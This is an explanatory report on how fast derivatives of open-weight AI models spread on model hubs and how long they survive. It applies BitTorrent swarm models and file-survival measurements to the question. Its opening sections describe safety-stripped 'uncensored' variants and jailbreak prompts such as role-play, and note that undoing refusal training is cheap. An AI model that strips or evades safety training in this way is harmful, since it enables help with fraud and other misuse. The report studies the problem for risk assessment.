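# How fast and how durably derivatives of open AI models spread: evidence from file-sharing research and model hubs

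## Open models, their derivatives and peer-to-peer file sharing

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training, and a typical language model has billions of them. A computer needs only the weights and a few small configuration files to run the model. Anyone with these files can use the model without asking the developer, train it further, or publish an altered version. People publish most of these versions on model hubs, which are websites that host models for download. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,669,509 public repositories on the largest hub, Hugging Face, on 28 February 2026. A repository is one model page and its files, and most studies count repositories.

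Some altered versions of open models no longer refuse dangerous requests, because someone has removed the training that made the original refuse. The developer cannot recall these versions, so it matters how quickly they multiply after a release and how long they stay available, and whether anyone could forecast either on the day the weights come out. In the 2000s, researchers asked similar questions about films, games and music on peer-to-peer networks, where users copy files directly from one another's computers. They produced mathematical models and long series of measurements.

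Many people call all downloadable models "open source". *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) follows the Open Source Initiative and reserves the term for models whose developers also disclose enough about the training data. The difference hardly matters for copying, because the weights alone are enough to make a new version.

### From a base model to a file on a laptop

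A base model is the published model from which others descend. A derivative is any model made from another, and Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation distinguishes four types. A fine-tune is trained further on new examples and has its own complete set of weights. An adapter is a small file of additional weights that a user loads on top of the parent model, and it does not work without it. A merge combines the weights of two or more models, so it has more than one parent. A quantized model is compressed by storing each weight less precisely, for instance in 4 bits instead of the parent's 16.

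Compression and file-format conversion are special cases because they are meant to leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The result is essentially a repackaged copy of the model, though the hub records it as a derivative.

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for example, is a language model with eight billion weights. It comes as four large numbered files of weights, along with a configuration file, a licence and some smaller items. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up about 16 gigabytes, too much for the memory of many laptops. A user of llama.cpp, a free program that runs language models on ordinary processors, converts the four files into a single GGUF file and then compresses it. A common four-bit version takes up 4.9 gigabytes, compared with 32.1 at 32 bits per weight. The compressed model is slightly less accurate, usually not enough to matter in everyday use, and it runs without an internet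 connection.

If someone had fine-tuned the model before anyone compressed it, the file on the laptop would be a grandchild of Meta's release, and Meta would have had no part in either step. Such a chain of models is called a lineage. The people who convert models have become important in their own right. According to Longpre and colleagues, three organisations that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025.

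### Safety-stripped variants

Developers train most chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud. A safety-stripped variant is a derivative deliberately altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests; its makers often call it "uncensored". Undoing refusal training is cheap and usually reduces the model's general ability only slightly. The account that makes such a variant is its producer, and an account that converts and republishes it is a repackager.

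A jailbreak prompt has the same aim but leaves the weights unchanged. It is text, perhaps a role-play or a request in code, that gets an intact model to answer something it would normally refuse. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, points out that writing such prompts takes skill and that the company running the model can often block them later. In a stripped variant, the change is in the weights, so every copy includes it and users need no skill. No company runs the model for the user, so none can patch it.

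This definition is based on the maker's purpose, which does not guarantee the effect. Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories whose names, tags or descriptions suggested an altered model of this kind, and tested 20 representative models on unsafe requests. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. The labels are therefore an informative but imperfect guide to whether a model will comply.

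### What a hub records

Derivatives can be followed over time on a hub because it shows when each repository appeared, which model it came from and how often people have downloaded it. For example, Unsloth republished Alibaba's *Qwen3.5 9B Base* in 2026, and the page for its copy showed 2,528 downloads for the past month and a link to Alibaba's original.

The creation date is the most dependable of these. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found it accurate for every model uploaded since 2 March 2022, when Hugging Face began to log it. All older models are dated 2 March 2022.

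The parent tag is less reliable because it depends on what the uploader reports. Uploaders name the parent in the model card, the descriptive file that accompanies a model, and Hugging Face infers the type of relation unless they specify it. Only 67% of the 1.86 million models that Laufer and colleagues collected had a model card. An uploader can also leave the field empty, through carelessness or to hide the model's origin, and all of that model's descendants then lose their link to the base model.

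Survival is also hard to study because a list of the hub's contents shows only what exists on the day someone makes it. Even Longpre and colleagues, who had access to Hugging Face's internal download logs, covered only models that were still public when they collected the data, so models that had disappeared earlier are missing, along with their downloads. To learn when repositories vanish, a researcher has to list them repeatedly and compare the lists.

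### What a download count counts

Download figures are an imperfect measure of spread because they count requests to a server. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* page, the servers add one download each time a computer requests a designated file, by default a small configuration file. Requests for only a file's details, which transfer none of its contents, also count. Each GGUF file counts separately, so copying a whole repository that contains several compressed versions registers several downloads.

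Hugging Face counts downloads by repository, not by user. According to its *Publisher Analytics* guide, it does not remove repeat downloads by the same user, so someone who loads the same model on a fresh cloud machine every morning adds to the total each time. A repository also does not always match a single model. Hugging Face recommends that publishers put compressed versions in a separate repository, which splits one model's downloads across several pages, while a page that holds several models shows only their sum.

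Automated software also adds to download counts. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automatic tests keep downloading OPT-125M, a small, old model that hardly anyone uses. To limit this effect, they exclude downloads made more than a year after a model's creation from much of their analysis. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) also attributes inflated download totals, especially for small models, to bots, test systems and repeated requests.

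Comparing two totals gives a rough idea of the inflation, though neither source makes the comparison. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025) puts the raw total for the whole hub at 45.4 billion downloads on 1 October 2025. Longpre and colleagues, who counted at most one download per user per day, found 2.2 billion for June 2020 to August 2025. The periods and sets of models differ somewhat, but not enough to explain a twentyfold difference, so most of the public total is probably repeat downloads.

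Outsiders also see little of a model's download history. Hugging Face publishes one figure for the last 30 days and one for all time, and gives daily records only to the organisation that owns the repository, if it has a paid plan. Since July 2025, Lambert and Brand have saved the totals of all public models every day and calculated the differences. For earlier months they had to ask Hugging Face for data on the leading developers. The differences can also be unreliable, because the all-time totals sometimes fall, which a cumulative count should never do. In a forum thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a user who kept such daily records reported that the totals of three popular models had fallen by 4% to 10% within five days in June. Hugging Face staff replied that this was a known issue. Some repositories have no figure at all, and Sokhansanj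 found this among the stripped variants too.

Download counts can also understate how widely a model is used and shared. A company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of people from its own machines, which counts as a single download. The counts miss copies on other hubs and files that people share on disks or through file-sharing networks. This could be a bigger problem for stripped variants than for ordinary models, since a takedown gives people a reason to move their copies to places the counts don't cover.

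The download figures still have some value. Lambert and Brand report that the other usage data they could find correlated strongly with Hugging Face downloads. Likes, the approval marks that users give to a model page, track downloads less closely. Among 66,909 established models, Wu and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between the two (1 would mean an identical ordering). A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* treats downloads as a proxy for relative attention, not as a measure of deployment. That seems right, because a count can show that one variant drew more interest than a similar one over the same months, but not how many people have either.

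### How BitTorrent works

BitTorrent is a method for distributing a large file without storing it on a central server. *The BitTorrent P2P File-Sharing System*, by Pouwelse, Garbacki and colleagues, describes how it worked in 2003 and 2004, when it was becoming the dominant file-sharing system. To share a film, for example, a person creates a small descriptive file called a torrent, posts it on a directory website, and keeps a computer online, with the complete film on it, as the first seed.

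Someone who wants the film finds the torrent in the directory. The torrent contains the address of a tracker, a server that lists the computers that have the film or are downloading it but stores no part of the film itself. The tracker sends the user's computer some of their addresses, 20 by default, and the user's computer contacts them directly.

The film is split into on the order of a thousand pieces. Downloaders swap pieces on a tit-for-tat basis, so each uploads while still downloading, and newcomers add capacity as well as demand. A downloader who has all the pieces becomes a seed for as long as the computer stays connected. The computers exchanging a file at a given time are its swarm. If the last seed leaves, the remaining downloaders can still finish if they hold every piece between them. Otherwise, nobody can finish until someone with a complete copy returns.

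### Spread and durability

Spread can mean that people make new variants, copy existing ones, or download either. One of these often changes without the others. When Longpre and colleagues excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, they removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on the hub but only 2.4% of the downloads. A single popular new repository may therefore add far more downloads than a thousand others.

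The number of derivatives also depends on what is counted. Hugging Face (2026) counts more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family, or more than 200,000 if every model tagged Qwen is included. Lambert and Brand exclude repackaged copies and models with five or fewer downloads. Their rule is suitable for measuring which base models developers prefer to build on, but estimating how hard it would be to remove a stripped variant requires counting the repackaged copies too.

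Durability can mean that a copy still exists, that people can find it, or that they still want it. On Christmas Day 2003, a large BitTorrent tracker went offline for 98 hours, and the number of films available through the directory that Pouwelse and colleagues were monitoring dropped from 1,675 to 1,017. The missing films were presumably still on their owners' disks, but new users could not reach them. Similarly, when a hub deletes a repository, it removes a public copy and the address where people looked for it, but leaves every private copy untouched.

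People can stop using a model long before it becomes unavailable or hard to find. Hugging Face reports that engagement with open models tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, whereas a model's page can stay online for years. A stripped variant from 2023 may still be available and easy to find after interested users have moved on to a better model. Whether it counts as durable depends on whether the concern is continued availability or continued use.

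### Why file-sharing research might help

People share both open models and files on peer-to-peer networks by copying large files for free, often in a burst after release, and anyone who has downloaded a file can pass it on. Removing one copy leaves the others in place. File-sharing researchers have also been able to follow files over their whole lifetimes, which is mostly not possible with public data from model hubs. Pouwelse and colleagues plotted the lifetimes of over 14,000 files.

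An obvious reason to doubt the comparison between model hubs and file-sharing swarms is that a hub is a central server. A file in a swarm lasts only while volunteers keep their computers on, so it can disappear when people lose interest. On a hub, the company stores the file, and a model can remain available even if nobody has downloaded it for a year. The hub can also delete a very popular model immediately, which no single member of a swarm can do. Popularity protects a file in a swarm, but it might even shorten a stripped variant's life on a hub by drawing attention to it. Because of these differences, the mathematics used to describe swarms has to change for hubs.

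The contrast is only partial. BitTorrent in its early years relied on central trackers and directories, as the Christmas failure showed. A hub's users hold complete copies of models that they can upload again after a deletion, much like seeds that have gone offline and may come back. No published study appears to have fitted a swarm model to data from a model hub, so it is unclear how much of the older research applies to hubs.

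## Mathematical models of how a shared file spreads and dies out

A file can spread quickly through a peer-to-peer network because everyone who has a copy can upload it. *Performance Modeling of BitTorrent Peer-to-Peer File Sharing Networks* (Xu, 2013) describes the simplest case. Suppose one computer has the file, about a thousand others want it at the same moment, and sending a copy takes an hour. After one hour two computers have the file, after two hours four, and after ten hours 1,024. A single server with the same connection would need 1,023 hours to send that many copies one after another. BitTorrent is even faster because it shares files in pieces.

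With supply growing at this rate, a file's reach depends mostly on how many people want it. The models therefore start from the arrival rate, λ (lambda), the number of new people who start downloading per hour. Whether a file survives in a model depends heavily on the assumptions about λ.

### Constant demand

Qiu and Srikant (2004), in *Modeling and Performance Analysis of BitTorrent-Like Peer-to-Peer Networks*, assumed that λ stays constant. They built a fluid model, in which the numbers of downloaders and seeds change smoothly, like the water levels in two connected tanks. Newcomers flow into the downloaders' tank at the rate λ. They move on to the seeds' tank as they complete the file, and seeds drain away at a rate γ (gamma), so a seed stays for 1/γ hours on average. With x downloaders and y seeds, the equations are:

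dx/dt = λ − θx − u

dy/dt = u − γy

θ is the rate at which downloaders give up, and u is the number of downloads completed per hour. The swarm's total upload capacity limits u, unless the downloaders' connections are the bottleneck. Each downloader contributes almost as much capacity as a seed, since it nearly always has a piece that someone else needs.

Setting both rates of change to zero gives the steady state. The average download time in this state does not depend on λ, because capacity grows with demand. An obscure film should therefore download as fast as a popular one. As long as downloaders share with each other, the steady state exists no matter how quickly seeds leave, so a file in this model never dies.

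That is an artefact of treating people as a fluid. If one person arrives every 100 hours and seeds for 4 hours, the steady state contains 0.04 seeds, and in the equations this fraction of a seed goes on uploading forever. In a real swarm, an average of 0.04 seeds means there is no seed about 96% of the time. Qiu and Srikant were mainly interested in download speed, and they always kept at least one seed online in the simulations they used to check the model. Xu also describes models that count whole seeds. In these, a swarm that reaches zero seeds can never recover, and its lifespan is the average time it takes to reach zero.

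Demand was also not constant in the one real swarm that Qiu and Srikant observed. They shared a 530-megabyte file and logged its swarm for about three days. Within the first day, the arrival rate halved from 3.6 to 1.8 people an hour, and the average time a seed stayed fell from about 17 hours to under 4. The model matched the number of seeds well, but only after they entered these changes by hand.

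### Fading demand

In 2005, Guo, Chen and colleagues, in *Measurements, Analysis, and Modeling of BitTorrent-like Systems*, replaced the constant arrival rate with a falling one. They had 48 days of records from a busy tracker in late 2003, and the number of newcomers to a file fell roughly exponentially after its release:

λ(t) = λ₀ · e^(−t/τ)

The initial arrival rate is λ₀, and τ (tau) is the time the rate takes to fall to 37% of λ₀. If λ₀ is 10 people an hour and τ is 48 hours, the rate falls to 3.7 people an hour after two days and 1.4 after four.

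As arrivals become rarer, the gaps between them grow. The average gap at time t is 1/λ(t), which in this example is 6 minutes at the start and almost 15 hours after ten days. Early on, the stays of many seeds overlap. Later only one seed is left, waiting for the next downloader, and if that person arrives after the seed has gone, nobody online has the complete file. Guo and colleagues therefore date the file's death to the moment T when the average gap becomes as long as a seed's average stay:

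1/λ(T) = 1/γ

Substituting the formula for λ gives λ₀ · e^(−T/τ) = γ, and solving for T gives the lifespan:

T = τ · ln(λ₀/γ)

The total number of people who want the file is λ₀τ, the area under the arrival curve. The γτ people who arrive after T fail to get it, so the share who fail is γ/λ₀.

Suppose again that λ₀ is 10 an hour and τ is 48 hours, and that seeds stay for 4 hours, so γ is 0.25. The file then lives for 48 × ln 40, or about 177 hours, which is just over a week. In all, 480 people try to download it and 12 of them, or 2.5%, come too late. Changing one number at a time has very different effects:

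| Change to the example | Lifespan | People who want the file | People who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 177 hours | 480 | 12 (2.5%) |
| Ten times the initial demand | 288 hours | 4,800 | 12 (0.25%) |
| Seeds stay ten times as long | 288 hours | 480 | about 1 (0.25%) |
| Interest fades half as fast (τ = 96 hours) | 354 hours | 960 | 24 (2.5%) |

Multiplying the initial demand by ten adds only τ · ln 10 to the lifespan, or 110.5 hours here. It does not change the number of people who fail to get the file, because the file dies when arrivals have fallen to one every four hours, and the number of people still to come at that point is the same whether the file started with 10 downloaders an hour or 100.

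Slower fading, by contrast, lengthens the lifespan in direct proportion. This makes a file's survival hard to forecast at release, because initial demand is visible within hours but τ can be measured only as interest fades.

### How well the lifespan formula fitted

The tracker records covered more than 1,500 files, and Guo and colleagues could follow about 550 of them from release to death. They estimated λ₀ and τ for each of these files from the arrival times and used them to calculate its lifespan. The calculated lifespans averaged 8.34 days, and the measured ones averaged 8.89. Most files lasted between 30 and 300 hours. The exponential curve fitted individual files fairly well, with an average deviation of about 6% on a logarithmic scale, and fitted best for files with many downloaders.

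The formula predicted download failures less accurately. On average, about 10% of downloaders could not complete their file, fewer than predicted. In the journal version of the paper, *A Performance Study of BitTorrent-like Peer-to-Peer Systems*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2007) attribute this gap to volunteers who kept seeding for longer than the model allows for, which would also explain why files lasted slightly longer than predicted.

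The close match in lifespans is good evidence that the formula has roughly the right shape, but it was not a forecast, because Guo and colleagues estimated λ₀ and τ from each file's whole history, which is not available on the day of release. Their sample also leaves out files that were still alive when the 48 days ended, so 8.89 days probably understates how long files on that tracker lasted.

To simplify, the derivation assumes that the original uploader leaves as soon as one other person has the complete file, and that nobody who leaves comes back. It counts people who voluntarily abandon a download as never having wanted the file. It also counts a file as dead when no complete copy is online, but later measurements contradict that assumption.

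Guo and colleagues estimated how much difference returning users could make. More than 85% of the people in their records downloaded more than one file, with an average break of 58 hours between sessions. If they had also uploaded their older files each time they came back, files would have lived about six times as long. A failure rate of 10% would have dropped to one in a million, whereas making seeds stay ten times as long would have cut it only to 1%. These figures are calculations for a proposed system, not observations. They show how much a file's death, as the formula defines it, depends on copies staying offline, since hundreds of people may still have the file on their disks at time T.

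### Random gaps and the busy period

The lifespan formula also uses the average gap between arrivals, but real gaps vary. At time T the swarm has about one seed on average, and if people arrive at random, it will have none about a third of the time. The file may well have died out before then, during an unusually long gap.

Menasche, Rocha and colleagues (2009), in *Content Availability and Bundling in Swarming Systems*, model chance directly, using a result from queueing theory. They treat the swarm as a queue with unlimited servers, in which users arrive at random, join without waiting and leave after a while. A busy period begins when someone joins an empty swarm and ends when the last user leaves. In the simplest version of the model, a file remains available for as long as its swarm's busy period lasts.

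If people arrive at a constant average rate λ and stay for an average time s, there are λs people in the swarm on average. The chance of finding nobody there at a given moment is e^(−λs). Each empty period lasts 1/λ on average, the usual wait for the next arrival. If a busy period lasts D on average, the swarm is therefore empty for this share of the time:

(1/λ) / (D + 1/λ) = e^(−λs)

Solving for D gives the average busy period:

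D = (e^(λs) − 1) / λ

With one arrival every two hours (λ = 0.5) and an average stay of 4 hours, the swarm has two people on average and a busy period lasts about 13 hours. If the average stay is 2.5 times as long, at 10 hours, the swarm has five people on average and a busy period lasts about 295 hours, or more than twelve days, so the file stays available about 23 times as long.

Longer stays help much less in the formula of Guo and colleagues, because demand keeps falling and the lifespan grows only logarithmically with the length of stay. Neither paper combines the two results, but together they suggest how a swarm ends. In the earlier example, with stays of 4 hours and a τ of 48 hours, the average busy period is about two months when two people arrive per hour. Arrivals fall to one every four hours in only about four days, and by then the average busy period is 7 hours. Someone watching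 this swarm would therefore see little sign of danger until shortly before it ended.

### Self-sustaining swarms

A lone downloader may lack some of the file's pieces, so in a more detailed version of Menasché and colleagues' model, the busy period ends when no publisher is online and the number of downloaders drops below a threshold. *Estimating Self-Sustainability in Peer-to-Peer Swarming Systems* (Menasché, Rocha and colleagues, 2010) then calculates how many people a swarm needs to be self-sustaining, meaning that its members hold every piece between them without the publisher's help. The publisher in this model is always online, so the file never disappears, and the model is used to estimate how often the other members would have every piece without the publisher.

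On average, a downloader has any given piece for about half of the download. If the file has B pieces and each takes 1/μ hours to download, the average number of downloaders who have a given piece is λ(B − 1)/(2μ). The chance that none of them has it is e raised to the negative of that number. Multiplying this chance by B gives a good estimate of how often at least one piece is missing, as long as the result is small.

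A swarm needs an average of 20 downloaders to be self-sustaining 99.9% of the time if the file has 10 pieces, and 29 if it has 1,000, so the number required barely depends on the size of the file. A large file needs fewer arrivals per hour to keep the swarm at that size, because each person takes longer to download it.

Menasché and colleagues compared these estimates with detailed simulations of BitTorrent for files of up to 51 megabytes, and the two agreed closely. For a 4-megabyte file, a swarm with one arrival a minute was self-sustaining only about 10% of the time, while one with eight a minute hardly ever needed the publisher. People who stay on as seeds also help, because a piece can be missing only when no seed is present.

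Most files never attract a crowd of this size. The average file in the 2003 tracker records had only about 102 downloaders over its whole life. *Towards a Dynamic File Bundling System* notes that requests for the many files with modest demand are too rare to sustain a swarm, so a server or a dedicated seed has to do most of the uploading.

### Why bundling keeps files available

Publishers can make a swarm larger by putting several files into one torrent, for example all the episodes of a television series. Suppose there are K files, each with its own audience arriving at the rate λ and each taking a time s to download. If everyone who wants one file downloads the whole bundle, people arrive K times as often and stay K times as long. The average number of people in the swarm is then K²λs, and the average busy period becomes:

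(e^(K²λs) − 1) / (Kλ)

Menasche and colleagues prove that bundling K files lengthens the busy period by a factor of e^Θ(K²), so the exponent grows in proportion to K². The result holds even when the files differ in popularity, and it does not require the publisher to come online more often for the bundle than for a single file.

If one person arrives every two hours for each file and each file takes four hours to download, a single file stays available for about 13 hours at a time. A bundle of two lasts about 2,980 hours, or four months. A bundle of three would last about 5,000 years, which is unrealistic because no audience keeps arriving at the same rate for that long. The gain is smaller if the files share an audience. When the same people want all K files, bundling makes them stay longer but brings in nobody new, so the exponent grows only in proportion to K.

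Menasche and colleagues tested the idea with real BitTorrent software on about 150 computers in PlanetLab, a worldwide research network. They used 4-megabyte files, each with a new downloader every 150 seconds on average. The publisher left for good after one person had a complete copy, and everyone else left once they finished downloading. Single files and bundles of two or four stalled after only a few more downloads. Downloads of bundles of six, eight and ten continued until the end of the 25-minute experiment.

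This roughly matches the model's prediction when at least nine people have to be present. The model predicts that, after the publisher leaves, a bundle of three files will stay available for less than a minute, a bundle of four for under ten minutes and a bundle of six for almost two and a half hours. Adding more files than necessary only made downloads slower, with the ten-file bundle taking about 66% longer than the six-file bundle.

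Unpopular files gain the most from bundling. In another experiment, the publisher was online only intermittently, and one of four files was much more popular than the others. The popular file took an average of 329 seconds to download on its own, while the bundle of all four took 405. Each of the other three files took longer than 405 seconds on its own. People who wanted only the popular file waited an average of 76 seconds longer for the bundle, but their downloads kept the other files available.

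### When demand levels off

Menasche and colleagues warn that their model overestimates availability if arrivals fall substantially before the busy period ends. This makes it unreliable for the first weeks after a release, when demand usually drops fastest. They argue that it suits older swarms better, because they found many in which arrivals had become fairly steady. Of 1,155 swarms sharing the television series *Lost*, 911 were already more than a month old when the measurements began. In one typical old swarm, a few new peers were still arriving about 900 days after its creation.

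An exponential curve fitted to the first weeks would miss that trickle. With a τ of 48 hours, the expected number of arrivals after 900 days is effectively zero. A forecast of long-term survival therefore needs both the speed of the initial decline and the level at which demand settles.

Even steady demand may be too weak to keep a file available. If one person a day arrives and stays for four hours, the swarm is empty about 85% of the time, so most newcomers find nobody to download from.

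## What measurements of BitTorrent found about file survival

In the swarm models, a file's survival depends on how often new people arrive and how long they keep seeding. Between 2003 and 2011, several research groups measured both on public BitTorrent sites. They also tested the lifespan formula's assumption that a file is lost once its last seed leaves.

### New files in their first month

For *Unraveling BitTorrent's File Unavailability*, Kaune, Cuevas Rumín and colleagues (2009) tracked every new torrent on Mininova, then the largest torrent directory, for 38 days from 9 December 2008. They repeatedly asked the trackers how many seeds and downloaders each torrent had, collecting data on 46,227 torrents and about 29 million users. In the summer of 2009 they watched another 832 torrents more closely, asking each computer they could reach every ten minutes which pieces of the file it held.

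Of the 46,227 torrents, 38% lost all their seeds within a month, and 72% of those had none after five days. The 38% figure is probably too low, because Kaune and colleagues could not watch torrents that appeared late in the period for a full month. Of the torrents they watched for more than 30 days, half had no seed for over 16 days.

Menasche and colleagues monitored new torrents from the same directory between August 2008 and March 2009 and found similar results. Of the 45,693 swarms they followed for at least a month, fewer than 35% had a seed online throughout their first month. Over the full seven months, almost 80% of the swarms had no seed 80% of the time. The agreement is reassuring, but both groups studied the same directory in overlapping months, so availability on other sites may have been better or worse.

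### How long people kept seeding

Most people disconnected soon after they had the file. Pouwelse and colleagues tracked one popular video game from its release on 10 December 2003 until it disappeared from the network on 11 March 2004. Of the 53,883 downloaders they could contact, only 17% stayed online for more than an hour after finishing, 3.1% for more than ten hours, and 0.34% (183 people) for more than a hundred. The longest stay was 83.5 days, and the game was available for 92, so a handful of people may have kept it available in its last weeks.

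In the 2009 data, 75% of seeds left within four hours. Four hours would be long enough in a busy swarm, where the next person arrives within minutes. But in over 45% of the torrents where seeds were often missing, the longest gap between arrivals was far more than ten hours, so a typical seed would have left long before the next downloader came.

### Swarms that survived without a seed

Kaune and colleagues tested whether files survive without seeds by combining the piece lists of all the downloaders left in each seedless swarm. In 86% of these swarms, at least one piece was missing. In the other 14%, the downloaders still had the whole file between them and kept downloading at an average of 21 kilobytes a second. These 14% were larger than the rest and contained 24% of all downloaders in seedless swarms.

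More than half of the users in these swarms were behind firewalls, which can block such requests, so some of the missing pieces may have been on computers that the researchers could not reach. But without a seed, 80% to 85% of downloaders averaged less than one kilobyte a second, which suggests that the pieces they needed were missing from the swarm.

Kaune and colleagues then compared the swarms that survived without a seed with those that failed. The averages below are for one day after release and for the last hour before the seeds were gone:

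| | Survived, after one day | Failed, after one day | Survived, last hour | Failed, last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaders online | 163 | 90 | 281 | 112 |
| Seeds online | 18 | 21 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Copies of the rarest piece | 21 | 24 | 9.2 | 1.6 |
| Users who left within ten minutes | 8% | 7% | 3% | 21% |

In the last hour, the swarms that survived were larger and more stable than those that failed, and they had almost six times as many copies of the rarest piece. After one day, however, the two groups differed clearly only in their number of downloaders and, to a lesser extent, in download speed. The swarms that later failed had slightly more seeds. The type and size of the file made no difference. The comparison rests on a fairly small group of at most 116 torrents, which is 14% of 832 and assumes that all 832 lost their seeds.

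The failed swarms were also much bigger than the self-sustainability model of Menasché and colleagues would suggest. In that model, an average of 29 downloaders is enough to keep a file of 1,000 pieces available without a seed, but the failed swarms averaged 112 downloaders in the hour before their last seed left. Many of them may have been much smaller than this average, but turnover is probably part of the explanation too. The model assumes that people stay until they have the file, whereas here about one in five left within ten minutes.

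Many left because their downloads had stalled. In the first of the two close observations, people whose swarm lost its seeds had a median download speed of 0.06 kilobytes a second, compared with 36 for everyone else. Where the file could no longer be rebuilt, 89% of the affected downloaders gave up, compared with 34% in the swarms that survived. Each person who gives up takes some pieces of the file with them, which slows the download for the others and leads more of them to quit. Fewer people then finish and become seeds. Kaune and colleagues found that this cycle often ended a torrent.

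### Seeds that came back

Many of the people who gave up would have got the file if they had waited. In 64% of the torrents that lost all their seeds, at least one seed later returned. In one typical case, the last seed left in the middle of the third day and downloads stopped within minutes. There was little activity for about two days, until seeds reappeared and downloads resumed.

An outage lasted 43 hours on average, and the recovery that followed lasted 13 hours. At those averages, a torrent that alternates between the two has a seed a little under a quarter of the time. The true average outage was probably longer, because the 43-hour figure excludes outages that had not ended when the study did. Some of the torrents that showed no recovery may also have come back after the study ended.

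Kaune and colleagues attribute the returns mainly to software settings. Popular BitTorrent programs rejoined old swarms by default at every launch, so a person who opened one to download a new film would also resume sharing last week's, perhaps without noticing. The researchers could not count these people because BitTorrent users have no permanent identity.

Only 11% of the downloaders in failed swarms stayed online until they could finish. Including those in swarms that survived without a seed, 23.5% of all affected downloaders got their file. Counting the time a file is available after seeds return, rather than stopping when they first disappear, at least doubles the measured lifespan for half of the torrents.

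BitTorrent programs may keep looking for a swarm long after its tracker has closed. According to OSNews, Kian Bradley noticed that many trackers were dead, took over the abandoned web address of one, and found that many BitTorrent programs were still trying to connect to it. These programs had evidently kept old torrents in their lists, although some may not have finished downloading the files.

The 2009 paper also includes a simulation of what would happen if people always shared their old files when they came online for something new. It used 100 torrents that had lost their seeds, with real records of over 235,000 downloads:

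| Seeding behaviour | Average time spent seeding after a download | Downloads that failed |
|---|---|---|
| As observed | 3.4 hours | 20% |
| Twice as long | 6.9 hours | 14% |
| Ten times as long | 34 hours | 0.66% |
| Old files shared again at every return | 3.4 hours | 0.13% |

In a simulation, sharing old files again prevented more failures than seeding for ten times as long. Guo and colleagues had calculated an even larger effect, but the simulation is more convincing because it uses recorded arrivals instead of a smooth curve.

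### Counting the dead and counting the survivors

Other measurements give the impression that BitTorrent files hardly ever disappear. For *Heterogeneous download times in bandwidth-homogeneous BitTorrent swarms*, Murai, Rocha and colleagues recorded every swarm listed by a popular torrent search engine, once a day for ten days in November 2011. About 130,000 of the roughly 150,000 swarms had a seed, as did over 90% of the swarms with more than two members.

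These figures are compatible with the 38% loss in the first month because the samples are different. Kaune and colleagues started with every new torrent and counted the ones that failed, whereas a list of current swarms contains mostly files that have already survived for some time.

Suppose a directory gains 100 torrents a day. Half of them die after 5 days and half after 500, and the directory removes the dead ones. After a couple of years it will list 250 short-lived torrents and 25,000 long-lived ones. Because of this survivorship bias, someone who samples the list will conclude that 99% of torrents last well over a year, although half of all those published are gone within a week.

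Leaving out the smallest swarms strengthens the effect. A dead torrent usually has nobody in its swarm, so counting only swarms with more than two members usually excludes it. The figure of over 90% therefore applies to files that several people were sharing when the measurement was made, and it can't be used to predict whether a new file will survive.

Survival rates look much worse in directories that keep their dead listings. For *Unraveling the BitTorrent Ecosystem*, Zhang, Dhungel and colleagues collected 4.6 million torrents from five directories over nine months. When they contacted the trackers in April 2009, only about 1.2 million torrents had anyone in their swarm. Two weeks later, Menasche and colleagues took a snapshot of over a million swarms and found no seed for 62% of the books.

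| Study | Torrents counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kaune and colleagues | All new torrents in one directory | 62% kept a seed through the first month |
| Menasche and colleagues | New torrents followed for at least a month | Under 35% had a seed for the whole of the first month |
| Zhang and colleagues | All torrents collected from five directories | 26% had at least one user |
| Menasche and colleagues | Books in one directory on one day | 38% had a seed |
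| Murai and colleagues | Listed swarms with more than two members | Over 90% had a seed |

A model hub's public list, which omits deleted repositories, has the same bias as a directory that removes its dead torrents.

### Bundles outside the laboratory

The snapshot of books also provides some evidence on bundling, which in theory keeps files available for much longer. Among collections of books, 36% had no seed, compared with 62% of book torrents overall. Some of the collections without seeds were part of larger ones that had them. For example, 23 collections of *Garfield* comics had no seeds, but a single torrent containing all of them had seven. Excluding such cases, Menasche and colleagues found that 25% of collections were unavailable.

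The difference was even larger for the television series *Friends*. Of its 52 torrents, 28 were bundles of episodes, and 21 of these had a seed, compared with only 2 of the 24 single episodes.

Bundling may not be the whole cause, because publishers may put more effort into seeding large collections, and collections may be more popular. The average book collection had 4,216 downloads, compared with 2,578 for a typical book torrent. But a file that is easier to get will also be downloaded more, so the two effects cannot be separated using these data.

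*Strategic bundling for content availability and fast distribution in BitTorrent* (Han, Chung and colleagues, 2014) avoided this problem by replaying real BitTorrent records with different files paired together. All nine pairing rules made files more available and quicker to download than no bundling. Pairing a popular file with an unpopular one worked best in most cases, while pairs of unpopular files did relatively poorly. The paper also cites an earlier measurement in which users downloaded 94% of the files in a bundle. This supports an important assumption of the theory, because bundling would achieve little if people downloaded only the one file they wanted.

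### Whether the old figures still hold

No study published between 2022 and 2026 appears to have followed new torrents from their release, so the 38% has no recent equivalent. Recent data show that people still use BitTorrent heavily. *MagnetDB* (Seidenberger, Pursell and Maiti, 2025) covers 28.6 million torrents collected between December 2018 and September 2024. After an initial surge of older torrents, new ones appeared at a fairly steady rate. *Statistika omrežja BitTorrent na podlagi metapodatkov iz DHT* (Šijanec, 2026) covers another 1,021,992, collected in 84 days from April to July 2026. One of the ten largest files in that thesis is an archive of almost two terabytes whose name suggests that it contains AI image-generation models.

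Neither collection can be used to estimate survival. Both rely on the distributed hash table, a directory that BitTorrent users' computers maintain jointly and that has largely replaced trackers for this kind of research. A torrent that nobody is sharing or looking for does not appear in the directory, so the data again include only surviving torrents.

Šijanec also found that 72% of the torrents that reached the project from Finland in 2023 came from a single person or group using eight internet addresses. That uploader seems to have stopped since, and Finland's share of the torrents fell sharply.

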